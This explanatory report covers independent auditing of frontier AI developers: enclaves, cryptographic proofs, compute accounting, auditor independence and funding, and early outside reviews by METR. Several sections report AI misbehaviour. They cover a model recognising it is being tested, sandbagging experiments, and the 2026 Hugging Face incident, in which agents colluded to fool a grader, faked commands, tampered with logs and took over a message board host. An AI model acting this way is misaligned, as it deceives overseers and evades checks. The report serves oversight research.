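The simplest answer is to let a few trusted people see the secrets under strict conditions. Auditors could work at the company's offices, or on laptops that the company issues and monitors. Companies negotiating a merger use *clean teams*, whose members see the other side's confidential information but stay out of decisions in which they could misuse it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest background checks, penalties for leaks, and dividing the most sensitive information among several auditors so that no one person can leak all of it.

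Companies could do all this now. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises when they studied the Hugging Face attack, according to MINT Research. But the precautions can hinder the audit. At Northfell, one auditor might notice missing computing power while another heard an engineer mention an unfamiliar model, and neither would learn much unless they could share what they found. Monitoring the auditors' laptops protects the company's files, but it may also let the company see what the auditors are looking for.

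Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Conversations may also expose fewer secrets, since an engineer can explain why a training run took place without handing over the code. However, auditors who spend months among the staff may come to like them too much to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called such an arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

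A company could also have an AI system read its sensitive records and give the auditors a summary that leaves out the secrets. The auditors would then have to decide whether to trust the AI system, which would be harder if the company they were auditing had built it.

### Secure enclaves

A *secure enclave* is a protected environment inside a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It lets an auditor and a company bring their secrets to the same machine without showing them to each other. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that previously, either the company had to risk handing over its model or the auditor had to risk handing over the test.

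OpenMined is the nonprofit behind PySyft, the software that AVERI and Google used in their August 2026 pilot. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computing service. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a new key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down.
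2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip, so both parties can check that the chip is genuine and is running the software they agreed on.
3. The company uploads its model and the auditors upload their questions. Each also uploads the code it needs.
4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. Either can black out trade secrets, provided that a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
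5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they chose beforehand.

AVERI used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate questions that no model had processed before, about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute had used GPT-2, a small model with public weights, and five questions from a public dataset. Neither organization risked exposing a real secret in that trial, so the Google pilot was a considerable advance.

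The pilot gave weaker protection than the design is meant to provide. Trask and colleagues acknowledge two gaps besides the Google code that the partners couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm exactly what was in it, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint.

Data in an enclave should stay secret unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested, so an auditor who distrusted Google would have had to take part of the guarantee on trust. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, which seems reasonable for a first attempt. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions.

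The pilot tested the audit method more than the model. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. AVERI graded only the model's answers, so the enclave made black-box testing more confidential without extending it to the model's internals. Auditors could in principle use an enclave for white-box tests too, because their code would run beside the weights, but the company would have to approve that code.

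The other limitation is that the pilot used only one chip, while models with trillions of parameters (another word for weights) need many, with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues plan to try this next. They say encryption adds less than 5% computing overhead, but the figure comes from a 2023 publication by Nvidia, the chip's maker, so it may not hold for a large cluster.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

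An enclave doesn't by itself show that the company uploaded the same model its customers use. A *cryptographic commitment* can help. The company runs the model's weights through a formula that produces a short string of characters, then gives the string to the auditors. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the string, but changing even one weight would produce a different string, so the company can't quietly swap the model and claim it is still the one it committed to.

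The auditors also need to know which model produced a given answer. They could check this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Northfell would run the committed model on a question and convert the record of its calculations into a proof. The auditors would check the proof against the commitment to confirm that the model gave that answer, but would learn nothing about its weights.

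Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, about 1% the size of a trillion-parameter model, takes close to 15 minutes. One of the best systems for whole answers can certify 86 to 174 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute on one machine. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take 6 to 12 minutes, and auditors often want thousands of answers.

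Newer methods are faster but have drawbacks. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that took 92 seconds to produce a proof for a 64-layer language model with an input of about 4,000 tokens, after a one-time setup of about 24 minutes. But its developers haven't yet built the zero-knowledge part, so the proof shows that the calculation was correct but doesn't guarantee that the model stays secret.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the company commit to the whole calculation and then reveal only a sampled path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full zero-knowledge proof for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. But the auditor checks only a sample and sees the weights along the chosen path, so the method may suit a company that can safely reveal a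 tiny part of its model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish such proofs as certificates, which people could check without an independent auditor. This could work for properties with a mathematical definition, such as some kinds of fairness and privacy. But nobody has agreed on a mathematical definition of "won't help anyone build a biological weapon", and somebody still has to choose which properties are worth proving. The company would also normally see the auditor's question to run the model on it, so these proofs wouldn't replace enclaves.

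### Accounting for chips and training runs

Proofs about one model don't show how much computing power went into others. In the Northfell example, the company's records left 120,000 chip-days unexplained, but this figure is reliable only if the rest of the records are accurate. Northfell attributed 200,000 chip-days to known training runs. If those runs had needed only 100,000, the unexplained total would be 220,000.

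Auditors could check this with *proof of training*, meaning evidence that a particular model came from the data and calculations the company describes. One method is to repeat parts of the training. The company saves copies of the model at regular intervals, records the data it used between them, and commits to both before it knows what the auditors will check. The auditors choose some intervals at random, rerun them and compare the results.

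Suppose a company has falsified a fraction *f* of the intervals and the auditors check *k* of them. The chance of finding at least one false interval is about 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If 5% are false, 60 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If only one in a thousand is false, 60 checks give about a 6% chance. Checking a sample of intervals is therefore much better at exposing a largely invented training history than at ruling out a small, important change.

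A rerun may not match exactly even if nobody has cheated, because computers can round numbers slightly differently. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a way to compare training steps that allows for these differences. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional reruns with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour. Their method can also show whether particular data was in the training set, which would help an auditor who suspected a company of training its model on the test questions. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters.

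A zero-knowledge proof of an entire training run would avoid showing the data to auditors, but it is much harder to produce than a proof of one answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training takes a long time, involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times longer than the step itself. A short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take between 33 and 67 hours to prove.

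*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this overhead by certifying properties of a finished model instead of its whole training history. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof took 131 seconds, after a commitment that took a little over two minutes per billion parameters. If that rate held, the commitment for a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half. A company could do this once per release, but auditors still wouldn't have a full record of how the model was trained.

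These experiments each deal with individual models, but compute accounting requires auditors to track every relevant chip a company uses, including rented ones, for months. Brundage and colleagues suggest using *data diodes*, devices that let information travel in only one direction. With a diode, a data centre could report that it was still running an approved model without giving auditors a way to send commands into it. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers also discussed analog sensors, which might, for example, measure a data centre's electricity use without reading its files.

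### What if the company leaves something out?

A proof about one model can't show that a company has no others. Brundage and colleagues call this the problem of *completeness*. Auditors need confidence that nobody has withheld anything that would change their conclusion. Compute accounting can limit the size of a hidden training run, but it wouldn't reveal that an employee had carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

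Rewards for whistleblowers could uncover things that meters don't measure, because an employee who knew about a secret model or a theft would have a financial reason to report it. The scheme might cost little if there was nothing to report. But if nobody comes forward, it could mean that nothing is wrong, that nobody has noticed a problem, or that the reward is too small to risk a career for.

Auditors also need a way to respond when a company refuses to show them something. Brundage and colleagues want a fair process for settling disputes, and they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company has no good reason for refusing, as financial auditors already can. This would discourage open refusals, but it wouldn't help with records the auditors didn't know to request.

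### The Volkswagen problem

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests. The cars ran cleanly during the tests and polluted far more on the road. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how to protect AI evaluations from deception, which they call the "Volkswagen problem".

An AI company could cheat in a similar way, so auditors want to check that the model they test is the one customers use. A model may also behave better during a test without anyone having planned it. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators "I think you're testing me" during a test of whether it would flatter people's political views. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2026 that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. For its main case studies, the company chose transcripts in which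 the model didn't mention being tested, but it conceded that this was weak evidence that the model hadn't noticed.

A model might also hide what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes experiments with models that deliberately did badly on tests. Changing the prompt didn't reliably bring out their full ability, but training them on a single correct demonstration did. The training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Auditors can use the method to better estimate how dangerous a model might be, but they would need permission to train it.

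Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems seemed to be at least a few months away from being able to scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine audits. The log tampering in the Hugging Face attack came about six months later, though nobody has shown that the agents were trying to fool an outside auditor.

### Does it matter who is asking?

Models often receive information about who is using them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's email address in the text it gives the model. For Transluce's August 2026 study of how this information affects models' behaviour, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues invented or collected 280 identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave the model each person's name, email address and a short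 description of their work, and kept the tasks the same.

The researchers tested each identity on about 100 items per task, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the grading task and Sonnet 5 for the other three. The table compares the well-known AI figures with the ordinary Americans.

| Task | What the researchers measured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to do in an ethical dilemma | The model's confidence that it would really do it | −1.4 percentage points |
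| Look at a very hard question without solving it | Its estimated chance of getting the answer right | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade an AI's answer out of 10 | The grade | −0.11 points |
| Respond to a request that might be harmful | How often it refused | Little difference |

These average differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, and the effects were much larger for some individuals. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. For Emily Bender, another of the well-known AI figures, suspicion rose by 14 points. Zhong and her co-authors stress that these results reflect the models' training and are not evidence about the people.

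The other person with an especially large overall effect was Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. That investigation relied largely on transcripts the agents had already produced, so his identity couldn't have changed them. But the result shows why it matters whether an auditor questions a model directly or studies its earlier behavior.

The researchers then compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two of the models were less confident about their own behaviour when she was the user than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, did so 64% of the time. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, although their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at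 63%.

Most of the study's measures concern what models say about themselves or how they grade text, and none tested whether models hide dangerous abilities from auditors. The researchers chose tasks that had shown an effect in a smaller trial and dropped others that hadn't, including one in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating. When they repeated much of the study on GLM-5.2, the people with the largest effects were different, and Askell fell to 45th place. An auditor therefore can't use the results to correct a test score, but has good reason to doubt that tests with made-up users will predict how a model treats everyone.

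Chiodo told Krywko that auditors shouldn't rely on test environments alone and must find a way to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author who leads Transluce, objected that checking random conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. He also admitted that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

Chiodo's approach suits common problems, such as a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because they will turn up in a large enough sample of ordinary use. Steinhardt's objection is stronger for rare disasters. Auditors should not wait for a real user to build a weapon to find out that a model will help, so they still need artificial tests, even if a model might recognise them. Sampling real use would also expose customers' private conversations to the auditors, who would have to protect them as carefully as the company's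 secrets.

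## Who would do the audits, and who would check the auditors?

Auditors would attack a model's safeguards, check a company's computing records and interview its engineers, which takes several kinds of expertise. They should also have no stake in the result, but many of the few people with the expertise own shares in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to draw audit teams from several kinds of organisation, restrict members' conflicts of interest, and set up a separate body to inspect the teams' work.

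### Who could do the work?

Brundage and colleagues list evaluation companies and nonprofits, accounting firms, law firms, security testers and government bodies as possible auditors. Evaluators such as METR know how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, but they have few staff. Accountants have long experience of checking records and managing conflicts of interest, but few could tell whether a model was underperforming on purpose. Some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors, but people in that field have much less experience with AI-specific problems, such as protecting model weights.

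A lead auditor would bring the specialists together, as subcontractors or in a consortium, and take responsibility for the whole audit. Otherwise each firm could assume that another had dealt with a problem. If Northfell, the invented company, hired a security firm separately, that firm might tell only Northfell about an unprotected copy of its model's weights. The founding paper therefore recommends that the lead auditor see security findings even when they come from a separate contract.

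Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also argues for mixed expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to assess management, internal controls and evidence. She thinks neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in who does the audits. She points to a new joint service from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which writes a standard for AI agents. The service combines an accountant's examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. It is much narrower than a frontier AI audit, but it gives the two professions practice at working together.

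Universities could supply many more auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who often have the technical skills already and could use the extra income. Some of them will want jobs at the companies they audit, which creates a conflict of interest even if they have never worked in the industry.

Maurice Chiodo wants an audit team to match the developers role for role. He told Krywko that if the auditors lack a role, "then that role can't be audited". At Northfell, an auditor who had never run a data centre might accept a vague excuse for the 120,000 missing chip-days. But a three-week test of one chatbot doesn't need a data-centre engineer. Chiodo's rule is best suited to company-wide audits, though it makes them harder to staff.

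### Are there enough auditors?

In August 2026 METR had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said the organization could raise the money it needed but was limited by talent. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), from a US government agency that had asked for public comments, had already reported that too few people could evaluate AI systems, especially for work that needed several kinds of expertise.

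A rough calculation suggests that the field still has enough people for basic audits. If an AAL-2 audit takes about 26 months of one person's work, which is what $1 million buys at AVERI's planned cost per employee, auditing each of the seven large developers once would take about 15 people working for a year. The field has a few hundred people, although many work for governments or are busy with other tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect that the field could cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but not all at the highest.

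Legislators may ask for more than one audit a year. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. For seven developers, that would mean at least 28 assessments a year. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, told Irwin that continuous auditing is "a really intensive ask", though she doesn't think the problem is insurmountable.

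Illinois has already passed an audit requirement. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) criticizes the law for relying on a profession that doesn't exist. In Europe, a shortage of auditors could excuse developers from outside evaluation, because the EU's code of practice requires signatories to bring in independent evaluators only if they can find qualified ones.

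Demand may eventually attract new firms, as it did in product testing. But a handful of large organisations still dominate that industry because they can spread the cost of laboratories and accreditation over many products. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of AI auditors, so that different firms use different methods and no single firm's failure does too much damage, but the market may end up with only three or four big firms.

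The existing pool of evaluators is also socially narrow. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded AI safety research. Recruiting accountants and academics would also help answer that criticism.

### Why does it matter who pays?

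A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the findings, but they don't think this rule is enough. An auditor with a fixed fee still wants the next contract and may, without realizing it, go easy on the company. The company can also look for a lenient auditor from the start.

Careful auditors then lose business to careless ones, who can do less work and charge less. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a practising auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut.

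Nonprofit auditors can avoid some of this pressure. METR hasn't accepted funding from AI companies and, unlike AVERI, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But METR uses a lot of free computing credits from AI companies. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in credits for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR spent them on a model from the same family as the models that took part in the attack.

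Nothing in Stan's account suggests that the credits influenced the findings. But $400,000 is within the founding paper's estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, so an evaluator that gave up free credits would need a much larger budget. Donors who want independent auditors will have to pay for computing as well as salaries.

### How much can an auditor earn from one client?

Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if the client provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialist auditor would struggle to stay below either limit.

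Suppose an auditor has five frontier clients that each pay $1 million, so each provides 20% of the auditor's fees. To reduce each client's share to 10%, the auditor would need $10 million in total fees, so it would have to earn another $5 million elsewhere. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of clients.

| Frontier clients paying $1 million each | Share from each client, with no other work | Other fees needed to reach 15% | Other fees needed to reach 10% |
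|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $5.7 million | $9 million |
| 5 | 20% | $1.7 million | $5 million |
| 7 | 14% | None | $3 million |

Even an auditor that worked for all seven large developers would exceed the 10% limit if it had no other clients. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI. Auditors could also work for AI companies behind the frontier, or sell other services, as long as they keep audits separate from consulting.

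A strict limit on the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client would favour big accounting firms, but size doesn't guarantee independence. Enron paid Arthur Andersen roughly $52 million, which was well under 10% of the firm's total fees, but the partners who handled Enron had much more to lose than the firm as a whole. A fee limit would therefore also need a rule on how each firm pays and promotes the people who lead its audits.

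### Other ways to pay

The founding paper lists several alternatives to having the audited company pay for the audit. It doesn't discuss their drawbacks in much detail, but some are easy to foresee.

| Who would pay | Main attraction | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if an auditor misses an expensive danger | They have less reason to care about harm that their policies don't cover |
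| A fund run by a regulator | An unhappy company can't stop the auditor's pay | Politicians could cut the fund or put pressure on the regulator |
| Business customers in high-stakes industries | They need to know whether the product is safe | Each may wait for another to pay, and they may care only about their own product |
| A levy on the whole industry | Careless companies pay as well as careful ones | An industry body in charge of the money could favour lenient auditors |
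| A mixture of these | No single payer has complete control | Auditors may have to satisfy several payers who want different things |

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any one model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They note that even a small levy could pay for many more audits. For example, if frontier developers had combined revenue of $50 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million, enough for up to 50 AAL-2 audits at the minimum price. That is far more than the available auditors could carry out.

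Changing who pays won't help much if the company still chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a system in which companies pay fees and a new federal clearinghouse accredits auditors and assigns them to audits. An auditor that upset OpenAI could then get its next job without OpenAI's approval. But paying the fees would be optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless a law or their customers pushed them to join.

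The founding paper called for progress on payment models by the end of 2026. There was some, mostly in the form of proposals such as the federation's plan. Anthropic also published a framework that calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping around for an auditor, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Tech Policy Press had published a plan for a pooled fund under independent management, which would reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors fund a shared project. The plan cites the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran, as a precedent.

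Under the companies' largest joint commitment of the year, an accord with the White House released on 29 September, developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the commitment with audits of very different quality.

### Shares, jobs and contracts

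Brundage and colleagues say that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but they relax this in a footnote. Lead auditors couldn't own shares in the company, but other team members could if they disclosed them. Brundage and colleagues allow this because so many experts own such shares that a complete ban might leave too few auditors. Former employees of private companies also can't always sell their shares quickly. Indirect stakes are harder to avoid, since an ordinary index fund may hold shares in several frontier developers.

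The explicit ban covers shares in the company under audit. A lead auditor with shares in a rival could profit from a damning report, so a strict rule should cover shares in competitors too. The paper asks for disclosure of indirect conflicts and suggests a public register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, which would at least let readers spot these conflicts.

Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to work at Northfell soon has a reason to judge it leniently. But a long wait would exclude many of the people who understand the newest models best. As a compromise, the paper suggests that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question. For instance, someone who had just left Northfell could explain how its training records work, but couldn't decide whether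 the company passed the audit.

A company or audit firm could evade this rule by appointing a lead auditor in name only and having a subcontractor with a conflict of interest do the work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings. They cite a study of British financial audits as evidence that signatures improve results, presumably because people are more careful when their reputation is at stake.

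Standard contracts would set minimum access, independence and reporting duties for every audit. That would make it harder for a company to give a friendly auditor easy terms, and auditors couldn't compete by promising to look at less. AEF-1 is an early attempt at such terms, and in December 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside testers. The exact scope of an audit may have to stay secret, but Brundage and colleagues want the public to know who did the work, when, why and how.

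### Accreditation

The founding paper proposes a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. An organisation could earn accreditation if it had enough qualified staff and a good system for checking its own work. Governments might insist on this accreditation when they buy AI. People without certificates could still do limited technical jobs, which would help train new auditors without lowering the standard for those in charge.

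Under the proposal, evaluators and their allies would set up this programme themselves. That is probably the quickest way to begin, but it would let organisations that want to sell audits help decide who may sell them. They could set the requirements low enough for their own staff to meet, or high enough to keep out competitors. Outside supervision would reduce both risks.

SB 813, which California's legislature passed in August 2026, would require a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028, Stan reports. Brundage and colleagues had forecast that the most demanding audits, AAL-4, might be possible by late 2027. If both dates held, the technology for those audits would be ready before California had to certify any auditors.

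### Protection from lawsuits

An auditor that charges $1 million could be sued for hundreds of times that amount if its report lowered a company's share price. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. Independent researchers also risk being sued or having their accounts suspended, because testing a model's safeguards can break the company's terms of use.

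A legal *safe harbour* would protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Testers would have to report problems responsibly and couldn't steal or misuse sensitive information. If challenged later, they would have to show that they had met the conditions. AI companies could offer much of this protection now by promising in writing not to sue or ban such testers, but a contract can't stop a lawsuit from somebody who didn't sign it.

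Too much protection would create a *liability gap*, in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm. Suppose a law shielded Northfell from lawsuits because it had passed an audit, and shielded the auditor too. If a criminal then used Northfell's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everybody worse off.

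NTIA suggested in 2024 that independent evaluation may require holding auditors liable and protecting researchers. This is a sensible starting point, because customers rely on an auditor's opinion in a way they don't rely on a volunteer's bug report. An auditor could be protected from a company angry about an honest finding but still be liable to the public for a negligent one.

### An auditor of auditors

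Private accounting firms audit companies, while the PCAOB sets standards for their work, inspects some of their audits and can punish firms that break the rules. It is a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which must approve its standards. Brundage and colleagues like this structure because it lets a body use public authority while paying staff more than the civil service does.

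It is hard to tell how much the PCAOB has improved audits. Its inspectors keep finding carelessness and box-ticking, so they are evidently willing to criticise the firms they supervise. But the problems persist despite the inspections, and we don't know how bad audits would be without them. Clients also still choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to favour them, and the PCAOB has to counteract that bias.

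A PCAOB for AI, as the founding paper describes it, would accredit auditors, define the four assurance levels precisely and inspect completed audits. It could fine an auditor, withdraw its accreditation or refer a serious case to the authorities. It might also run a public website with each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions.

The most demanding way to check an auditor would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reached the same conclusion. This could reveal poor tests that the first auditor's paperwork would hide. But it would cost about as much as the original audit, take up the time of scarce experts and expose the company's secrets to more people. Repeating one audit in ten, chosen at random, would add only roughly 10% to the total cost and still give every auditor a reason to be careful.

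Inspectors would also need good records. If Northfell replaced its model a month after an audit, a second auditor couldn't fairly repeat the tests on the new one. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. For an AI audit, those records would have to include the model version, its settings and the test results, and perhaps a secure copy of the model.

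### Capture and delay

AI companies or audit firms could gain influence over the body that would supervise the auditors. Its staff would need expertise that mostly exists in those two industries, and many of them might hope to return to jobs there. Brundage and colleagues respond that a large share of the board should come from outside both industries. These outsiders would help with decisions about rules and penalties, but the board would still depend on expert staff to judge whether an audit was any good.

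A government could also capture the body that supervises the auditors. The Federation of American Scientists says recent Supreme Court decisions have made US agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. A body that needs a government agency to approve its standards would have some of the same problem. The founding paper proposes funding the body from several sources and letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. This might persuade a German hospital to trust an audit of an American company. It is harder to imagine the US government letting other governments choose who supervises the auditors of its most important AI companies, especially when audits involve military uses.

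Delay may be the more immediate problem. Legislators could take years to create such a body, and traditional standards take years to update, while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest that standards set the goals of an audit and let the methods change. For example, a standard might require auditors to look for hidden abilities without naming a specific test that will be obsolete for next year's models. Until the body exists, they want donors, insurers and AI companies to fund public reports on auditors' quality at least every three months, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

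Public criticism can embarrass a bad auditor but can't take away its licence. If legislators require audits before there are enough good auditors, companies will hire bad ones, but if legislators wait for the profession to mature, there may be too little demand for it to develop. US Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and Don Beyer were working on a bill to address this by having the government do some of the auditing while private capacity grows. Audits could then start sooner, but the government would have to recruit from the same small pool of people.

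## What happened when companies let outside reviewers in?

Several times between late 2025 and late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders study confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. METR did most of this work. It began by checking a single written argument, and a year later its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's reviewers saw more than they could publish, and the companies set many of the terms.

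### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on *sabotage risk*, the danger that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for some future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (28 October 2025) assesses that argument. The reviewers read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, saw other internal material, got written answers from Anthropic and interviewed its staff.

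The reviewers saw both the redacted and unredacted versions, so they could judge whether the redactions hid anything important, which ordinary readers can't do. They had much less protection against dishonesty. METR's staff thought the review came far closer than earlier work to the scrutiny they wanted, but they warned that their methods would not stand up to a developer who tried to game the process.

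Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels, though it fits that level imperfectly. An AAL-1 team is supposed to test a system itself, while METR mainly examined Anthropic's reasoning. But METR also interviewed staff, which the founding paper expects only from AAL-2 up.

In the other early example, outsiders criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss. OpenAI could not recall the model's weights after releasing them, and anyone could then test the finished model, so the reviewers were most useful while OpenAI could still change its methods. Their work was closer to peer review of a scientific paper than to an audit of a company, and could reasonably count as AAL-1 at most.

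In early 2026, Anthropic invited METR back to review its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The company again supplied an unredacted copy and other materials, and METR (2026) found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the report and issued a second version of its review on 3 March, with an appendix explaining the changes.

METR's next review was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether AI might automate the company's research. In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the small sample in the staff survey, METR objected that the questions were too coarse and that their framing could have influenced the answers. Its earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this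 kind. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. That possibility had become the main issue by November.

Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report, but much of the evidence was still missing. The section relied on internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and the survey, which Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers may not notice such omissions, so they are less likely to ask about them than about a blacked-out paragraph.

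Anthropic gave METR much deeper access three months after METR's critical review. This is encouraging, because critics of the present system worry that companies will stop inviting reviewers who embarrass them. But it is only one company's treatment of one evaluator, and Anthropic could have chosen otherwise.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August.

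The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. That search could easily miss agents that used the unapproved message board but took no part in the attack. When the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

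According to METR, the investigators checked whether anything was missing by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, they put their coverage of that activity at a little over 90%.

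But this check could only detect gaps relative to the board's own records, and the agents had other ways to communicate. They had also tried to falsify the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, though all the successful fakes the investigators found were small and obvious. OpenAI assured the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts. It also reported that agents had gained control of the system hosting the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the records. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out.

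The reviewers found that many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible hacking tasks and had worked together to fool the program that marked their answers. Their main finding was that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face more to learn how that program worked than to steal the answers.

#### What OpenAI kept out of scope

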